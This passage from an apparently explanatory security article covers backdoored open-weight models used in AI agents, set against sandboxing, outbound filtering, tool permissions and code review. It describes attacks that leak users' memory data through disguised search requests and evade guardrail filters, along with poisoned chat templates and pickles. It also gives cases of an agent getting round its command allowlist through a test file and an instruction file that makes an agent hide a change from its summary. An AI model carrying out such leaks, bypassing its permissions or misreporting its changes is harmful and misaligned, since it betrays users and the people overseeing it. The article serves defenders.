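The researchers also set parts of the trained layers to zero. When they did this to the late layers, where slabb says the backdoor was concentrated, the trigger still worked 77% of the time, down from 100%. Other layers must therefore have held enough of the backdoor to keep it working in most cases.

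Few users would type "bonsoir, Elliot" by chance, so an attacker would need a way to get the phrase into the agent's input. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar attack with a more ordinary trigger, "summarize today's meetings". That model output instructions for the agent's software to collect passwords and a record of the session, then send them to an outside address. A user could easily activate this backdoor, but someone testing the model as an office assistant could easily activate it too.

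ProjectDiscovery's title refers to "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The editor finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration doesn't itself add a backdoor, and the count doesn't show how many of these models have one. But people can now choose from thousands of modified copies of well-known models, and they can't verify a copy by comparing its hash with the original developer's, because the edit changes the weights.

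Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Leaks through ordinary tool requests

The models in those demonstrations made agents fetch or run something plainly suspicious. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested Back-Reveal, a less conspicuous method that needs only a memory tool and a search tool. Many assistants have both, since they store facts about the user between conversations and look things up online.

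The attacker fine-tunes a model for a particular group, such as people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and publishes it. The trigger is a combination of words that this group naturally uses, such as "caregiver" and "support". When the words appear, in any order, the model retrieves the user's details from the memory tool. It then sends the attacker's server a request that looks like a search, with the details encoded in the web address. The server returns relevant information, so the user gets a helpful answer.

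Zhang and Pei used 2,500 training examples for each trigger and mixed in ordinary examples so the model would otherwise behave normally. They tested three models, with about 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, in three subject areas. Each test used 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 5,000 general prompts without it. They counted an attack as successful if the model requested the user's details and then contacted the attacker's address. The user data was artificial, and the tools ran in a sandbox.

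| Words in the trigger | Success with the trigger | False activations on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Two | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Three | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Five | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, fell by less than 1%, so a user would be unlikely to notice a difference in quality. The false activations are more useful to a defender. Suppose a tester gives the model a fake memory, sends it 1,000 general prompts and records every tool request. At a false activation rate of 0.2%, the chance of seeing the theft at least once is

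$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

The tester wouldn't need to know the trigger but would have to examine the tool requests, because the written answers would look normal. An attacker could lower the rate with a longer trigger, but the backdoor would then activate for fewer users.

The attacker's server can also encourage users to reveal more. A filter might catch an explicit instruction to ask for the user's location, so Zhang and Pei trained another model to rewrite such instructions as factual remarks, for example that network performance depends on the provider and region. They tested both versions against a ranking step that discards irrelevant search results, followed by a filter. With NeMo Guardrails as the filter, 40.3% of the explicit instructions and 86.7% of the rewritten ones got through. With LLM Guard, the figures were 27.1% and 81.2%. Even a perfect filter of this kind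 would not have stopped the first leak, because it checks text coming into the agent and the details leave in the outgoing request.

The figures for longer conversations were calculated, not tested with people. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker would collect about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns if the user always cooperated, but only 0.8 if the conversation had a 25% chance of continuing usefully at each turn. These estimates are rough, because the formula printed in the paper gives 5.2 to 6.1 for the first case, depending on the filter. The high success rate for a single turn was measured directly and is the stronger result.

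### Three payloads in one sandbox

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent in a container that holds no passwords or keys. The agent can edit a copy of one project and run its tests. The only server it can reach over the network is a private one with approved Python packages, and outsiders can't upload to it.

The developer downloads a model with three separate faults. Its weight file is a pickle containing code to download a password stealer. Its chat template includes an instruction for the agent to fetch and run a script. Its weights contain a backdoor that, when triggered, makes the model write insecure code.

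| Control | Pickle downloader | Poisoned chat template | Insecure code from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Keeps it away from the host | Keeps any command away from the host | No effect |
| Tool permissions | No effect | Refuse a direct command to fetch the script | No effect |
| Outbound filter | **Stops the download** | **Stops the download** if the command gets that far | No effect |
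| No secrets in the sandbox | Leaves no credentials to steal | Leaves no credentials to steal | No effect |
| Review of generated code | Not designed to stop it | Not designed to stop it | **May stop it** |

The pickle runs as soon as the developer loads the model. The agent's tool permissions don't apply, because Python runs the code directly. The code then tries to contact the attacker's server, and the outbound filter blocks the connection. But by then the code has already run in the container and could have changed the project files, so the developer should discard that copy of the project along with the container.

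The template's instruction reaches the model with the next message. If the model follows it, the agent receives a command that is not on its permitted list and refuses to run it. But an agent that can edit files and run tests can bypass the list by putting the same command in a test and running the test. The outbound filter then blocks the download.

The sandbox does not block the insecure code. When the trigger appears, the model might write a login page that lets an attacker insert database commands through the password field. This requires no forbidden tool, secret or connection, because the developer asked for code. The page may pass every test that checks whether legitimate users can log in. The developer then copies the change into the real project and puts it on a public server, where an attacker can exploit the flaw. The other controls will not prevent this if nobody notices the flaw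 during review.

A template can cause the same trouble by telling the model to write insecure code, as in the OpenHands demonstration by Fogel and colleagues.

### Outbound filtering

The filter worked in this example because outsiders couldn't publish anything on the one permitted server. If the developer had permitted GitHub, the script in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration could have come from an approved address. Permitting Hugging Face would have let through the VShell program that Rapid7 found there. Who can publish at the permitted addresses therefore matters more than how few addresses there are. The safest approach is to download the model and packages first, check them, and then run the agent without a network connection.

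Agents sometimes need the internet to do their work. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* recommends limiting Codex to sites the user has chosen, and Codex has detailed settings for this. Zhang and Pei likewise call for lists of approved hosts. Such a list should block Back-Reveal unless the operator has approved the attacker's server, mistaking it for a useful source of information, but Zhang and Pei did not test this.

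A filter that checks only web addresses can miss commands that arrive through DNS, the internet's address system. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which a software project's setup instructions led an agent such as Claude Code to run a small script. The script fetched its commands from a DNS record and then gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The commands were never in the project, so neither the agent nor a scanner could have found them there.

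Stolen data can also leave through DNS, as it did with the malicious pickle behind CVE-2025-46417. An operator can close this route by giving the sandbox fixed IP addresses for its permitted servers and blocking all other name lookups.

Zhang and Pei also suggest limits on how much data a search request can contain. Their model used Base64url, an encoding in which each character carries six bits. A set of details that takes up $n$ bytes therefore needs about

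$$L = \frac{4n}{3}$$

characters. Details of 300 bytes need 400 characters, which would look odd in a short search. But if the operator allowed only 20 such characters per request, a backdoored model could still send the details in 20 requests. A limit on length slows the leak, and the operator would also have to limit the number of requests to unfamiliar servers.

### Tool permissions and secrets

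A sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach. The operator can also use tool permissions to limit what the agent does at the model's request. An agent that only answers questions about code needs to read files but not run commands. If the operator leaves out the command-line tool, the agent can't carry out the instruction in timdedid's template.

Many agents ask the user to approve each command. This works best when the command is short and the user understands it. In the Mozilla demonstration, the visible command looked like a routine setup step, and the harmful part arrived only when the command ran. The 0DIN researchers recommend that agents show what a command will execute. That is hard to do completely, because a program can fetch or construct further commands as it runs. A user who approves dozens of harmless commands a day may also stop reading them.

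Some tools are more dangerous together than alone. Zhang and Pei suggest that an agent that has read private memory should need separate permission before it contacts an arbitrary outside address. Each action is normal for an assistant, but Back-Reveal requires both. The restriction would also hinder legitimate requests, since a user who asks for nearby restaurants wants the assistant to combine a stored location with a web search.

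Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is more dependable, because malware can't steal a key that isn't there. If the agent needs access to a code repository or database, the operator can run a small program outside the sandbox that holds the key, checks each request and adds the key only to permitted ones. A backdoored model could still misuse permitted requests while it is running, but it could not take the key for later use. If the agent must have a key, a short-lived one with access to a single project limits the damage.

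Passwords are easier to remove than the material the agent is working on. A coding agent needs the source code, and a medical assistant needs some of the patient's history. Keeping secrets such as passwords separate protects neither, so the operator has to rely on outbound filtering or remove details the task does not need.

### Reviewing code that leaves the sandbox

Output can carry harm out of a sandbox even when the agent has no internet access. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which NVIDIA researchers gave Codex a small program that used a malicious software library. The library wrote an instruction file that told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI responded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.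 That is fair in this case, because the library could already run code. But a backdoored model could make the same change without a malicious library.

Reviewers therefore need to read the changed lines, not just the agent's description of them. They should also check that every change belongs to the task. The delay in NVIDIA's test would be easy to find, since a program that prints a greeting doesn't need to wait five minutes. A missing security check is harder to notice because there may be no suspicious line to read.

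Automatic tools such as CodeQL can search consistently for known types of flaw. However, an attacker can run the same tools before releasing a model and train it to write only flaws that they miss. Backdoors like those in AISLE's models are even harder to catch with general tests, because the models inserted their payload only when working on chosen software. A company's own code is more likely than standard exercises to include such a trigger, so the company can test the model on that code instead.

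Repeated use also gives the attacker more chances. If a reviewer finds each planted flaw with probability $q$, and the model plants flaws in $n$ separate changes, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - q^n$$

A reviewer who finds 90% of flaws has about an 88% chance of missing at least one in 20 flawed changes. This assumes that each discovery is independent. In practice, someone who found one strange flaw might stop using the model and check its earlier work, which would lower the risk.

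Generated code is worth reviewing even if the model has no backdoor, because models also write vulnerable code in response to ordinary prompts, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests. Developers can treat generated code like a contribution from a stranger, and first run it in a separate environment without production passwords. If the finished program can access only the data it needs, a flaw missed in review will expose less.
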